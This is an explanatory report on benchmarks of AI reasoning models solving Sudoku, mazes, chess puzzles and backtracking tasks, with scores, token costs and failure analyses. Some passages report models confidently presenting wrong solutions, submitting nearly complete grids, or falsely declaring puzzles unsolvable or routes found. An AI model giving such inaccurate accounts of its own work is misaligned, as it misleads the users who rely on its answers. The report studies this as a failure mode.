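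The October scores are also imprecise because they come from only 50 puzzles. A score near 54% is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way, so another sample could easily reverse the order of Astra and Opus 5.5 on Sudoku. Each model also ran at only one effort setting, so unlike MazeBench, these results don't include a comparison with reasoning turned off. The closest substitute is the small model from the previous section, which Davis and colleagues trained to give only the finished grid and which solved no puzzles.

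#### How the October attempts failed

Many of the Sudoku failures were attempts that never produced an answer. Claude Opus 5.5 hit the 100,000-token limit on 14 of the 50 puzzles, and those 14 attempts account for more than half of all the tokens it wrote on Sudoku. Six of Astra's calls and 11 of Sol's ended in a provider error, some after as long as 52 minutes. Excluding all these calls, the solve rates are 77% for Astra, 75% for Opus 5.5 and 56% for Sol. Those rates are probably too high, since the puzzles that run longest are likely to be the hardest, but they show how much the token limit and provider errors affect the ranking.

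Most of the wrong grids the models returned repeated a digit in a row, column or box (12 of Sol's, 4 of Astra's and 3 of Opus 5.5's). Checking the 27 rows, columns and boxes would have caught all of these. The models either didn't check the final grid this way or checked it badly.

The models failed differently on mazes than on Sudoku. Each model returned 14 to 21 routes that reached the goal but were longer than necessary. Each also returned 16 to 18 grids with the wrong shape, nearly always because one row had 29 characters instead of 30. A few routes crossed a wall or didn't connect the start to the goal.

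A 29-character row is a copying error. Maze-Hard requires the model to reproduce the whole 900-character maze with the route marked on it, while MazeBench requires only a list of moves. About a third of all attempts on Maze-Hard failed because the grid was malformed, so the scores of 12% and 26% understate how often the models found a shortest route. It is unclear by how much, since some of the malformed grids probably also contained bad routes.

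The overlong routes are better evidence of a reasoning failure. The models averaged under 15,000 tokens per maze, far below the limit, so in most cases they don't seem to have run out of tokens. Labelling every cell of a 30×30 maze with its distance from the start would prove which route was shortest, and would take around 9,000 tokens at ten tokens a cell. The models seem instead to have accepted a route that worked without making sure it was the shortest.

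### What a solved puzzle costs

Dividing the October figures per puzzle by the solve rate gives the price of each correct answer.

| Model, October 2026 | Tokens per solved Sudoku | Cost per solved Sudoku | Tokens per solved maze | Cost per solved maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 41,700 | $2.09 | 45,800 | $2.31 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94,100 | $1.89 | 55,100 | $1.12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42,700 | $0.43 | 95,500 | $1.00 |

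The models rank differently by tokens used than by money spent because their prices per token differ. Opus 5.5 used more than twice as many tokens as Astra for each solved Sudoku but cost slightly less, because its output worked out at about $20 per million tokens, compared with $50 for Astra. Sol was the least accurate model and by far the cheapest. A short program can check whether a Sudoku grid is correct, so a user could give each puzzle to Sol first and pass only its failures to Astra.

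Harder puzzles take more tokens. In Davis and colleagues' October test, the three models solved 96% to 100% of the hard Snowflake puzzles, which use six digits and typically need about three guesses. Each puzzle took 2,300 to 3,800 tokens and cost at most 13 cents. Sudoku-Extreme took 8 to 13 times as many tokens per puzzle. This is far more computation than the puzzles require, since the recurrent solver in the same paper, which has 800,000 parameters, solves nearly every Sudoku-Extreme puzzle in a fraction of a second.

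### Puzzles with unfamiliar rules

Ordinary Sudoku has the same rules every time, so a model may have learned good methods for it in training. *Sudoku-Bench* (Seely, Imajuku and colleagues, 2025), released by the Japanese company Sakana AI, was designed to test reasoning when the rules are new. It has 100 puzzles, of which 15 are 4×4, 15 are 6×6 and 70 are 9×9. Twenty are ordinary handmade Sudokus. The others add rules, such as lines along which digits must rise, or groups of cells with a fixed sum. Many start with no digits, and in one puzzle every printed clue is wrong.

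The best model of the time, OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort, solved 14% of the Sudoku puzzles when it had to give the whole grid in one reply. It solved 73% of the 4×4 puzzles, 7% of the 6×6 and 3% of the 9×9. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 11% overall, and GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, solved 2%. Because these are different models, we can't tell how much of the gap is due to reasoning.

Seely and colleagues also let the models place one or more digits at a time and see the updated board, ending the attempt at the first wrong digit. They report a slight improvement on small puzzles, but the 4×4 scores went up for four models and down for five. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 60% to 73%, and o3-mini's fell from 73% to 60%. The format gives the model an up-to-date board to read at each turn, but doesn't let it change a digit it has placed.

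Two of Gemini's attempts show when guessing works. One 6×6 puzzle has lines split into segments with equal sums. On one line, a segment of four different digits must add up to at least 10 and a segment of two can add up to at most 11, so each segment sums to 10 or 11. The model worked this out for two lines, ruled out two of the four combinations, and tried the other two until it reached the solution.

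The other puzzle, *Ascension*, is a blank 9×9 grid with arrows, where the digits along each arrow must add up to the digit in its circle. Its design forces five of the circled digits into increasing order, which forces one of them to be 6. A human expert found this in about four and a half minutes. Gemini instead started guessing circle values, rejected one after trying only one arrangement of the digits on its arrow, and ended with a wrong answer. An empty grid allows too many guesses to try, so a model that hasn't first narrowed the options gains little from being allowed to write more.

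In its own account of the benchmark, Sakana AI (2025) reports that models often placed digits that looked consistent until a contradiction appeared late. Some then submitted a nearly complete grid, and others responded that the puzzle was unsolvable or lacked information. Seely and colleagues report that the most common failure overall was a wrong solution presented with confidence.

Scores have risen since. Generative AI Art, a newsletter, reported that GPT-5 scored 33% on the full benchmark, about twice the previous best. In March 2026 The Aggregate Digest listed GPT-5 at high effort as the top scorer on the 9×9 puzzles, having solved 18 of the 70 (25.7%). GPT-5 dates from 2025, so these figures probably understate what the newest models can do. Both figures are also second-hand, and neither source gives the token limit.

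Token limits have distorted results on these puzzles before. Karasawa and Ichikawa (2026), in *HRMモデルの Sudoku-Benchへの適用*, tested Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the benchmark's separate set of 100 ordinary handmade Sudokus, with a limit of 8,192 output tokens. None solved any puzzle in a single reply. Gemini had run out of tokens on most of them, but it solved only 2% when the researchers removed its limit, so the limit only partly explains its zero. When the models placed one digit at a time, Sonnet 4.5 solved 4% and got fewer than five digits right on average before its first mistake.

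Those Sudokus have about 56 blanks each, as many as the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, but a search program hardly ever needs to backtrack on them. The models failed because they couldn't sustain a long series of correct deductions, not because they lacked clever search.

Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) try to prevent the problem in *BeyondBench* by shrinking or leaving out any puzzle whose estimated solution would use more than 85% of a model's output limit. This ensures that the answer fits, but the model may still run out of room while searching for it. A finished Sudoku takes only 81 digits, while the search in October took Opus 5.5 about 50,000 tokens.

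### How effort rises with difficulty, and where it stops paying

Even at a fixed setting, a model uses more reasoning on some puzzles than on others. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives GPT-5's results on 21 kinds of logic puzzle at four levels of difficulty, with five puzzles at each level. The results for four of these kinds show how much the pattern varies. Keen is a number grid with arithmetic clues. In Dominosa, the player divides a grid of numbers into dominoes, and in Galaxies, the player divides a grid into symmetrical regions. Each entry gives the number solved out of five and the average tokens per puzzle.

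| Puzzle | Trivial | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 5 (1,271) | 0 (798) | 5 (7,250) | 4 (17,960) |
| Keen | 5 (2,319) | 5 (5,098) | 5 (13,840) | 0 (40,030) |
| Dominosa | 5 (1,317) | 5 (10,460) | 5 (39,934) | 0 (21,611) |
| Galaxies | 5 (8,991) | 2 (21,186) | 0 (17,833) | 0 (5,402) |

On Sudoku, GPT-5 wrote about 14 times as much for a hard puzzle as for a trivial one, and the extra tokens were associated with correct answers. Its score of zero on easy Sudokus is odd, since it solved harder ones and wrote even less on the easy puzzles than on the trivial ones. Something other than difficulty probably caused the failures.

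On Keen, the model wrote 40,000 tokens per hard puzzle and solved none. On Dominosa and Galaxies, it wrote less as the puzzles became too hard, so it searched less on the puzzles that most needed it. The token counts alone can't show whether the model gave up, settled too early on a wrong answer, or lost track of the puzzle.

Being able to write out reasoning is also not enough. Early reasoning models had room to try candidates but made little use of it. On *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), another collection of grid puzzles, o1 solved almost none, like models that answer directly. Its successor o3 reached 3%, and large gains came only with the GPT-5 family and other reasoning models from late 2025.

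## How well do language models find the best chess move?

By mid-2026, the best language model found the right move in hard chess positions about as often as a group of strong human players. Much of that ability comes from writing out its reasoning before choosing a move. But networks built only for chess can play very well without written reasoning, so chess may need less trial and error than a hard Sudoku does.

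### What calculating a move involves

To calculate a variation (a sequence of moves and replies), a player must know where every piece stands after each move, think of the moves worth trying, find the opponent's best reply to each, and judge the position at the end. A mistake in any of these steps can lead to the wrong move.

It is White's turn in this position. Capital letters are White's pieces and small letters are Black's (K is a king, R a rook, B a bishop, N a knight and P a pawn).

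```
8  . . . . r . k .
7  . . . . . p p p
6  . . . . . . . .
5  . . . n . . . .
4  . . . . . . . .
3  . B . . . . . .
2  . . . . . P P P
1  . . . R . . K .
   a b c d e f g h
```

White can take the knight on d5 with either the rook or the bishop. Nothing defends the knight, so either capture wins a piece. But taking with the rook loses at once, because that rook was guarding White's back row. Black's rook moves from e8 to e1 and gives checkmate, since White's own pawns block the king's escape and no white piece can capture the rook or block the check. Taking with the bishop keeps White's rook on the back row, and White is winning.

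After the rook capture, 19 of Black's 20 legal replies leave White a piece ahead. To see by calculation that the capture is a mistake, a player has to find the one reply that punishes it, and learns very little from checking a few of the others. Checking the rules doesn't help either, since both captures are legal.

Language models usually receive the position as text in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), which lists the rows from top to bottom and uses numbers for runs of empty squares. The position above becomes `4r1k1/5ppp/8/3n4/8/1B6/5PPP/3R2K1 w`, where the final letter means that White is to move. To find that Black's rook can reach e1, a model has to work out from this string that every square between e8 and e1 is empty. It then has to update the board after each move it considers.

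### Epoch AI's Chess Puzzles

*Chess Puzzles* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, tests this skill on 100 positions that each have a single best move according to Stockfish, a leading chess engine. A program generated the positions by playing six random moves for each side and then having Stockfish continue at a randomly chosen strength. Stockfish at full strength then identified positions where one move was clearly best and the weaker version had missed it. The program discarded positions as too easy if the best move takes an undefended piece or takes a valuable piece with a less valuable one, which would rule out the example above.

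The model reads the position in FEN and may write up to 1,000,000 tokens, ten times the limit in the October Sudoku runs. It then submits one move, which counts as correct only if it exactly matches Stockfish's choice. The model gets no feedback before it submits, so it has to check its own work. Guessing at random among 30 legal moves would score about 3%.

Epoch AI also gave samples of 20 puzzles to five human players, who worked alone without an engine.

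| Player's rating | Correct | Average minutes per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 15 of 20 (75%) | 2.0 |
| 2035 | 15 of 20 (75%) | Not reported |
| 2265 | 10 of 20 (50%) | 3.2 |
| 1700 | 9 of 19 (47%) | 6.5 |
| 2000 (online rating) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 6.8 |

Together, the players got 57 of 99 right, or 58%. A player's score of 75% on 20 puzzles is uncertain by about 19 percentage points either way, which may be why the player rated 2265 did worse than the one rated 2035. The players might also have scored higher if they had spent longer on each position.

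No leading model had reached 40% when Epoch AI published the test in December 2025. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 64%, the best of 55 models, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). The human players attempted a slightly harder set, on which the models' average score is 5.4 points lower than on all 100 puzzles. If the same gap applies to GPT-5.6 Sol, it would score about 59% on the players' set, which is about the same as their average but well below the best two players. GPT-5.6 Sol is older than the models that attempted Sudoku-Extreme in October, so the best score may be higher by now.

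That 64% comes from the first version of the test. Epoch AI released a second version in October 2026, re-ran every model it could and stopped showing the old scores. It says the new scores are broadly similar to the old ones but not exactly comparable.

The revision followed an audit by an independent organisation, Generality Labs, which approved the benchmark but found some faults. Several Claude configurations had often used up their tokens without submitting a move, which counted as a failure. Their old scores therefore partly reflected the token limit, as some of the Sudoku scores did. The new version prompts a model to continue if its reply is cut off. If the model uses up all its tokens, the new version prompts it for an immediate move at the lowest reasoning effort.

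The auditors also found that token budgets varied between runs with the same version number, which makes small differences between the old scores hard to interpret. Epoch AI couldn't establish which version of Stockfish supplied the answers. This is probably a minor problem, since the generator kept only positions with one best move, but another version might give different answers for a few of them.

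### Knowing the rules, calculating and judging

A wrong move doesn't show whether the model misread the board, overlooked a reply or misjudged the final position. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) tested these skills separately with 3,500 questions. Some cover the rules, such as which moves are legal or where the pieces stand after a list of up to 15 moves. Others ask the model to recognise patterns such as a fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once, or to choose the comment that best fits a position.

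To test short tactics, the researchers used puzzles from the chess site Lichess with solutions of fewer than six half-moves (a half-move is one move by one side). The model had to give only the first move. To test position judgement, they asked the model which of five scores was closest to Stockfish's evaluation. The scores ranged from four pawns ahead for Black to four pawns ahead for White, in two-pawn steps.

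GPT-5 with reasoning on got 97% of the rules questions right but only 40% of the position judgements, where guessing would get 20%. The models did worst overall on short tactics, with an average score of 17.4% for finding the first move of a short combination, even though the positions came from a site where ordinary players practise.

Despite the 97%, GPT-5 still sometimes misread the board. Wen and colleagues found wrong answers in which it had put a knight on the wrong square or invented a piece. In others, it misapplied the rules, declared that there was no solution when there was one, or analysed the position well and then chose a different move. Models did significantly better when the prompt listed the pieces and their squares. A model can usually answer a rules question by reading the current board accurately, but to find a tactic it must also keep track of several later positions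 that appear only in its reasoning.

Turning on reasoning mode raised GPT-5's overall score from 44.0% to 79.3%, and the average gain over six models was 14.7 points. The token limit was also higher with reasoning on (32,000, against 8,192). GPT-5 still wrote about 1,200 tokens per question with the mode off, compared with 9,100 with it on, so the gain came from extending analysis that the model was already doing.

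### Playing whole games

Winning a game takes dozens of good moves in a row, and one blunder can lose it. In *LLM Chess*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) first tested language models against a weak opponent, a program that picks legal moves at random. Each model played 30 games and could ask for the current board and a list of legal moves before each move.

Only models trained to reason scored above 50%. On average, the reasoning models won 45.4% of their games and the others won 0.7%. Most of the non-reasoning models' games (71.9%) ended because the model failed to give a valid instruction or move, so those results are weak evidence of how well they play chess. GPT-4o had no such failures, so its results are more informative. Against an opponent that wasn't trying to win, it gave checkmate once, lost twice and drew the other 27 games, which lasted about 195 half-moves on average out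 of a maximum of 200.

Stockfish also graded the moves of a few models. A move counted as a blunder if it cut the model's estimated chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points.

| Model | Blunders | Stockfish's best move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini (not a reasoning model) | 31.3% | 4.1% |
| o4-mini, low effort | 11.2% | 10.8% |
| o4-mini, medium effort | 4.2% | 19.5% |

The two o4-mini rows are the most useful because they compare the same model at different levels of reasoning effort. With more reasoning, it blundered less than half as often and found the best move nearly twice as often. Even so, a 4.2% blunder rate is high over a whole game. If each move carried the same independent risk, a player making 40 moves would have an 82% chance of blundering at least once. A competent opponent will usually exploit a blunder, though a random one often fails to.

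To measure strength against better opposition, Kolasani and colleagues matched the best models against Dragon, an engine with adjustable skill levels, and calculated Elo ratings. Under the Elo system, a player rated R facing an opponent rated R′ should score on average

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R′ − R)/400))

with 1 for a win and ½ for a draw. OpenAI's o3 at low effort came out at about 758, slightly above the average for people on Chess.com, whose ratings the researchers used to set the scale.

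Newer models are rated much higher. Doroshenko (2026) reports in *AI Benchmark Digest* that GPT-5.5 at medium effort took first place on the same leaderboard in May 2026 with a rating of 1,532, just ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1,511. By the formula, a player rated 1,532 should score about 99% against one rated 758.

These ratings can't be compared directly with those of the people who tried Epoch AI's puzzles. A rating describes a player's results within one pool of opponents, and *LLM Chess Leaderboard* warns against comparing ratings from different pools. In April, Doroshenko covered a different leaderboard that rated Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1,869, more than 350 points above its rating in May, though the model didn't necessarily play any differently.

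Results also depend on how the model receives the game. Kolasani and colleagues scored games so that equal wins and losses give 50%. Against the random player, o4-mini at low effort scored 73.3% in the standard set-up, 95.0% when the board was given in FEN, and 96.7% when the prompt supplied the board and legal moves, leaving the model only to choose a move. Removing the list of legal moves lowered Grok 3 Mini's score from 61.7% to 36.7% but raised o4-mini's to 86.7%. Each figure rests on only 30 games, so some of the variation is chance. But a jump of more than 20 points from a simpler set-up suggests that the standard score partly measured how well o4-mini handled the requests for information.

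In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) had language models play one another in four modes. In "Bullet" mode, the model had to reply with only a move, and the program rejected any answer that contained reasoning. Nearly all the models played badly in this mode. Most did best in the modes that showed them the board and let them reason. In "Blindfold" mode, they got only the list of moves so far and had to reconstruct the board, which some of the stronger models, such as o3, did fairly well.

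None of the 13 models beat Maia-1100, a program designed to play like a human amateur and rated about 1,600 on Lichess. Some did worse than a player that moves at random, mainly because they forfeited games with illegal or unreadable moves. In a separate test, though, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 could name the piece on a given square and list its legal moves almost perfectly. By 2025 the best models could identify the legal moves but not choose well among them. All of these models predate GPT-5.5, and the reasoning models had at most 16,384 tokens per move, so the newest models might well beat Maia-1100.

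### Strong chess without search

All of these tests suggest that a language model needs to reason in writing to play chess well. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), by Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, showed that a network trained specifically for chess can play well without doing so.

Researchers took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in the positions, which produced about 15 billion estimates. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the estimate from the position and the move. During play, the network scores every legal move and a program picks the one with the highest score. The system still lists candidate moves and checks them, but it checks each one with a single learned judgement, without generating the opponent's replies.

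In the example above, a network like this should give the rook capture a very low score without producing the mating move. Its training data will have included many positions in which a rook leaves the back row unguarded, with engine estimates showing that this usually loses.

Against human opponents, the network reached a rating of 2,895 in blitz on Lichess, an online chess site, where each player has only a few minutes per game. This is very high, but it isn't equivalent to a grandmaster's tournament rating. Against other programs, the network's rating was only 2,299. One explanation Ruoss and colleagues give is that people tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on and give the network more chances to spoil a win.

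This way of playing can spoil a win. When several moves all have an estimated winning chance of nearly 100%, the network has no good basis for choosing one that makes progress. It can switch between plans without ever giving mate, so the researchers let Stockfish choose the move in some of these positions. The network also receives only the current board as input, so it can't detect when it is about to repeat a position for the third time, which allows the opponent to claim a draw.

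A broader objection is that the network still depends on search, which Stockfish did in advance. Labelling the training data took about 24 years of engine time, at 50 milliseconds per estimate, and the network learned to predict the results. Its play is no less impressive for this, since almost every position it meets after the opening is new, but the experiment therefore can't show how a system could acquire such judgement without search.

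It is also unclear how far the result applies to language models, because Liu and colleagues describe the network as a specialised design rather than a general language model. Some evidence suggests that general models can also play from learned patterns. GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, could play reasonable chess by continuing the written record of a game. Liu and colleagues attribute this to memorised patterns rather than reasoning, and Kolasani and colleagues object that such findings often come from a few models under ideal prompting.

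### Look-ahead inside a network

A network may look ahead within its layers without writing out any reasoning. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found signs of this in the network from Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source chess engine (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, 2024). The engine normally combines the network with a search, but they studied the network alone, which proposes a move after one pass through its layers.

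Leela's network is a transformer that treats each square of the board as a token, so researchers can examine what it stores for each square. Jenner and colleagues ran it on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version with a different solution. They copied the stored values for one square from the altered run into the original run and measured how much this worsened the network's choice of move. Most squares had little effect, but the effect was unusually large for certain squares involved in later moves, such as the square Leela would move to after the opponent's reply.

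They also found parts of the network that carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones, as one would expect if a future move influenced the present choice. Finally, they trained a probe on the network's internal values, as Shah and colleagues did for Sudoku, and the probe predicted Leela's best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where Leela's output indicated a single best line.

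The copying experiment is stronger evidence than the probe, because changing the stored values changed the move that the network chose. However, the researchers chose puzzles with one clear line of play. Their results show that the network can take a later move in that line into account, but not that it compares several lines or drops one after finding a refutation. The network had also learned from games in which Leela used its full search, so search had helped produce its judgement here too.

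### How much depends on trial and error?

The clearest way to separate the effect of search from that of learned judgement is to test the same network with and without search. Ruoss and colleagues did this with AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program, and its rating was several hundred points higher with search than with either of its networks alone. Learned judgement is therefore enough for strong chess, but search makes the play considerably stronger.

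Language models seem to rely more on written reasoning because their immediate judgement is poor. They play badly when they must answer at once, and o4-mini's blunders fell sharply with more reasoning effort. Some of that improvement may come from using the reasoning to list the pieces and keep track of the board, rather than from trying and rejecting moves. Wen and colleagues found that a piece list alone improves scores. Reasoning also can't fully make up for weak judgement, since a model that works through a line of moves correctly may still misjudge the final position. GPT-5 got only 40% of position judgements right with reasoning on.

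None of these tests measures how much each part contributes. One way to find out would be to run the same model on Epoch AI's puzzles with a program that shows it the correct board after every move it considers. If its score rose sharply, much of the difficulty would be in tracking the pieces. If the score barely changed, the model would be failing to consider the right moves or misjudging the positions they lead to.

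## How well do models notice a dead end and go back?

Reasoning models often write that they are reconsidering a step, but their checks miss many mistakes, and much of their apparent revision repeats earlier work. In a detailed measurement from October 2026, a small reasoning model's own checks caught fewer than a third of its invalid steps.

Recovering from a wrong guess takes three skills, and a model can be good at one and bad at another. In the 4×4 Sudoku from the first section, a solver that guesses 1 for the top-left cell has to notice that the grid can no longer be completed. It then has to go back to the grid as it was before the guess, erasing the 1 and everything it deduced from the 1, and choose a different move from there.

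### What unrepaired errors cost

Suppose a solution takes 110 steps, slightly fewer than any route in Maze-Hard. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 110 are right is 0.99¹¹⁰, or about 33%. At 99.9% per step, it is about 90%.

Checking can make up for a lower accuracy. If a solver makes a mistake with probability e at each step, and notices and repairs a share c of its mistakes, the chance that no mistake survives n steps is

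(1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

For 110 steps with a 1% error rate, this gives:

| Share of mistakes repaired | Chance of a correct solution |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| One third | 48% |
| Half | 58% |
| Nine tenths | 90% |

A solver that is right 99% of the time and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes is as accurate as one that is right 99.9% of the time and never checks its work.

The formula leaves out false alarms. If a solver catches every real mistake but also rejects 1% of its correct steps and never reconsiders them, its chance of keeping the whole solution falls back to 33%. The formula also leaves out the extra work of correcting a mistake noticed late. A solver that finds a contradiction twenty steps after the mistake has to work out which step caused it and redo whatever depended on that step.

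### Judging a position and choosing the next move

*FINEREASON* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested these skills separately on Sudoku, the Game of 24, logic-grid puzzles and graph colouring, in which linked points must have different colours. A program explored each puzzle in the smallest possible moves, such as adding or removing one digit, and recorded which positions could still lead to a solution. The researchers then selected 500 positions from each kind of puzzle.

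In the state-checking test, the model had to judge whether a position could still be solved. In the state-transition test, the prompt supplied that judgement and the model had to make the next move. The correct move was a new step that kept the puzzle solvable or, if the position was already a dead end, a return to the parent state, the position one move earlier. Each entry below gives the percentage of correct judgements, then the percentage of correct moves.

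| Puzzle | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 52.4 / 38.8 | 69.2 / 48.8 | 81.0 / 70.2 |
| Graph colouring | 56.4 / 49.4 | 92.6 / 46.4 | 94.6 / 65.0 |
| Game of 24 | 82.6 / 23.0 | 96.0 / 48.6 | 97.4 / 86.6 |
| Logic grids | 52.4 / 10.0 | 89.0 / 51.4 | 88.8 / 77.6 |

Guessing would get half the judgements right, except on logic grids, where 406 of the 500 positions were unsolvable, so a model could score 81% by always giving that answer.

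GPT-4o did badly on Sudoku because it called nearly every position solvable, recognising only 6.4% of the unsolvable ones. The two reasoning models, o1 and Gemini, recognised many more. The published precision and recall imply that o1 missed 27% of the unsolvable positions and wrongly rejected about 11% of the solvable ones, while Gemini missed 13% and wrongly rejected nearly half. Even o1's rate of false alarms is a serious problem for a search, because a solver that permanently dropped 11% of solvable positions would keep the solution through ten choices only 31% of the time.

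On Sudoku, most models were much better at moving forward from a solvable position than at going back from a dead end. Every model's most common error was failing to return to the position one move earlier. Models sometimes went back more than one move, or to the wrong grid. The reasoning models' next most common error was going back and immediately trying another digit, which broke the test's rule of one move at a time.

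Some of these "errors" would do no harm in a real search. A solver that goes back usually tries another digit next, and jumping back several moves makes sense when the original mistake was that far back. The test partly measures how exactly a model follows a set procedure, and its scores didn't reliably predict which models could solve a puzzle. In the Game of 24, o1 got 86.6% of next moves right but solved 54.1% of whole games, while the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash got 54.6% of next moves right and solved 83.7% of games. Chen and colleagues take such mismatches as a reason to distrust solve rates, but the mismatches are equally a reason to be careful with the step-by-step scores.

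*LR²Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 850 puzzles of six kinds, including Sudokus, logic puzzles and crosswords. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 23.6% of the puzzles completely and DeepSeek-R1 solved 20.0%, although both got more than 58% of the individual entries right. GPT-4o got 43.7% of entries right but solved only 3.2% of puzzles. One would expect this pattern if the models left their errors uncorrected, but poor backtracking may not be the only cause, because four of the six kinds also require knowledge of words or quotations.

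Both benchmarks tested models that are now far out of date. A newer test used Rodríguez Salgado's mazes that were unsolvable from the start. Medium reasoning effort cut GPT-5.4's false claims of a route from 25 of 28 to 6. In *TSLM* (2026), a model trained to write out whole search trees recognised 97 of 100 unsolvable Game of 24 puzzles, while models trained in other ways recognised none.

### What happens when a model can undo its moves

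To go back in written reasoning, a model has to reconstruct the earlier position from its own text. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removes that difficulty with Spatial-Gym, an environment that tracks the board and can let the model undo a move.

In each puzzle, the solver draws a line along the edges of a grid from a start to an end. The line can't cross itself and must obey rules marked on the grid, such as passing through certain dots or separating stones of different colours. People solve 98% of the puzzles. Eight openly available models attempted 500 of them in three ways: giving the whole line in one reply, drawing it one step at a time without an undo option, and drawing it step by step with one. In both step-by-step versions, the program showed the current board and the legal moves.

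GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model and the strongest of the eight, solved 21.6% of puzzles in one reply, 16.0% step by step, and 10.2% when it could also undo steps. With undo, though, its line reached the end in 94% of puzzles, compared with 85% step by step without undo.

One reason is that the environment made only some dead ends obvious. If a line boxes itself in, the list of legal moves is empty and the model can see that it must go back. But the list still looks normal after a line breaks a rule about stones or dots. The program reports whether the solution is valid only when the line reaches the end, and by then the attempt is over, so the model has to notice the broken rule itself to undo it.

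Kaesberg and colleagues also found that undo made the models' lines shorter, although the rules of harder puzzles require longer lines with more detours. For comparison, they used A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, to draw the shortest line to the end while ignoring the other rules. It always reached the end and solved 6.4% of puzzles. They argue that undo moves models towards drawing short lines that ignore the rules, which helps models that were solving fewer than 6.4% of puzzles and hurts those that were solving more. The results mostly fit this explanation. Several weaker models gained 1.1 to 2.7 points, but that is only about 6 to 14 puzzles out of 500, so luck may account for some of the gain. The drop for GPT-OSS is probably too big to be luck.

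The stronger models rarely went back. GPT-OSS typically took about 1.2 steps for every step in its final path, compared with 2.2 for Magistral Small, one of the weaker models. Kaesberg and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that strong models stick to their first decisions because training rewards confident answers and penalises self-correction.

GPT-OSS also scored 5.8 points lower with the undo option, which is puzzling because it hardly used it. The two strongest models lost accuracy with every change from the one-reply format, so the unfamiliar format may explain part of the drop, whether or not the models went back. Counting how many of the newly failed puzzles included an undo would help settle this.

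### Searching without a system

A model can recognise every dead end and still fail if it doesn't keep track of what it has tried. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, argue that reasoning models wander through the possibilities and skip some of them. They illustrate the cost with a tree that has d levels of two-way choices and m solutions. If q is the chance that the model doesn't skip a branch it needs at a given choice, its chance of finding at least one solution is

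1 − (1 − qᵈ⁻¹)ᵐ

With q = 0.9 and ten solutions, the model succeeds 99% of the time at depth 10 but only 38% at depth 30. With a single solution, those rates fall to 39% and 5%. The formula treats the solutions as independent, which overstates the benefit of having several when they lie on neighbouring branches. But it explains how a model can look reliable on shallow puzzles with many solutions and then fail suddenly on deeper ones. A proper Sudoku has only one solution, so the model fails if it skips the branch containing that solution.

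To measure how much models skip, the researchers asked six models to list every distinct ordering of a set of items, some of which were identical. This requires going through the options methodically but takes no insight. As the number of orderings grew, every model eventually missed some, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The reasoning texts contained other failures. In one Game of 24 with the numbers 2, 8, 12 and 13, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeatedly tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 before it found the solution 8 × (2 + 13 − 12). QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, alternated between two ideas about 90 times and ran out of tokens. On other tasks, models returned to the wrong decision point or reasoned from a position that an earlier step had already changed. Lu and colleagues attribute much of this to models having no separate record of open and closed branches, which an ordinary search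 program keeps automatically.

These are selected examples, so they don't show how common each failure is. The researchers also made the models write their reasoning in a fixed format so that a program could check it, and this may have caused some of the mistakes.

### Good and bad reasons to change course

In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted such failures in thousands of reasoning texts. They had a language model label each step as, for example, deriving a result, making an assumption or rejecting a branch. A program then assembled the steps into a tree and used the puzzle's rules to check which branches could still succeed. The main results come from Qwen3-8B on the Game of 24, planning problems such as stacking blocks, and ZebraLogic puzzles, where the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house.

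In one ZebraLogic text, the model split the problem into two cases at step 66. At step 86, it dropped Case 2, although that case could still have worked. In steps 87 and 88, it rederived in different words what it had established at step 68. At step 90, it wrote down a result that contradicted the assumption behind Case 1, but it didn't reject Case 1 until step 112. It moved on at step 113. Of the changes at steps 86 and 113, only the second was useful, but a program that looked for phrases such as "alternatively" would flag both. Across all three tasks, about half of the steps with such phrases left a branch that was already dead, so discouraging the phrases would suppress good backtracking about as often as bad.

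Li and colleagues estimated the effects of each failure. The middle column below shows the typical share of a text's tokens that went into the detour after the failure. The last column shows the odds of a wrong answer relative to texts of the same length on the same task, where 1 means no difference.

| What the model does | Tokens spent on the detour | Odds of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Derives something that its own results rule out | 2.6% | 2.90 |
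| Rejects a branch that could still work | 37.5% | 0.87 |
| Drops a branch that could still work, without rejecting it | 20.8% | 1.07 |
| Derives the same result again | 0.3% | 0.98 |

Invalid steps harm the answer most. About three quarters of wrong answers depended on an invalid step, and on every task the model's own checks caught fewer than a third of these steps. By the earlier calculation, catching and repairing a third of them would raise the chance of a correct 110-step solution only from 33% to 48%.

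When Qwen3-8B gives up on a good branch, it mostly just wastes tokens, because it often finds the answer another way. It returned to 20% to 70% of the branches it had dropped without rejecting, depending on the task, but to only 5% of those it had wrongly rejected. In that respect, it is close to the solver that never reconsiders a wrongly rejected branch.

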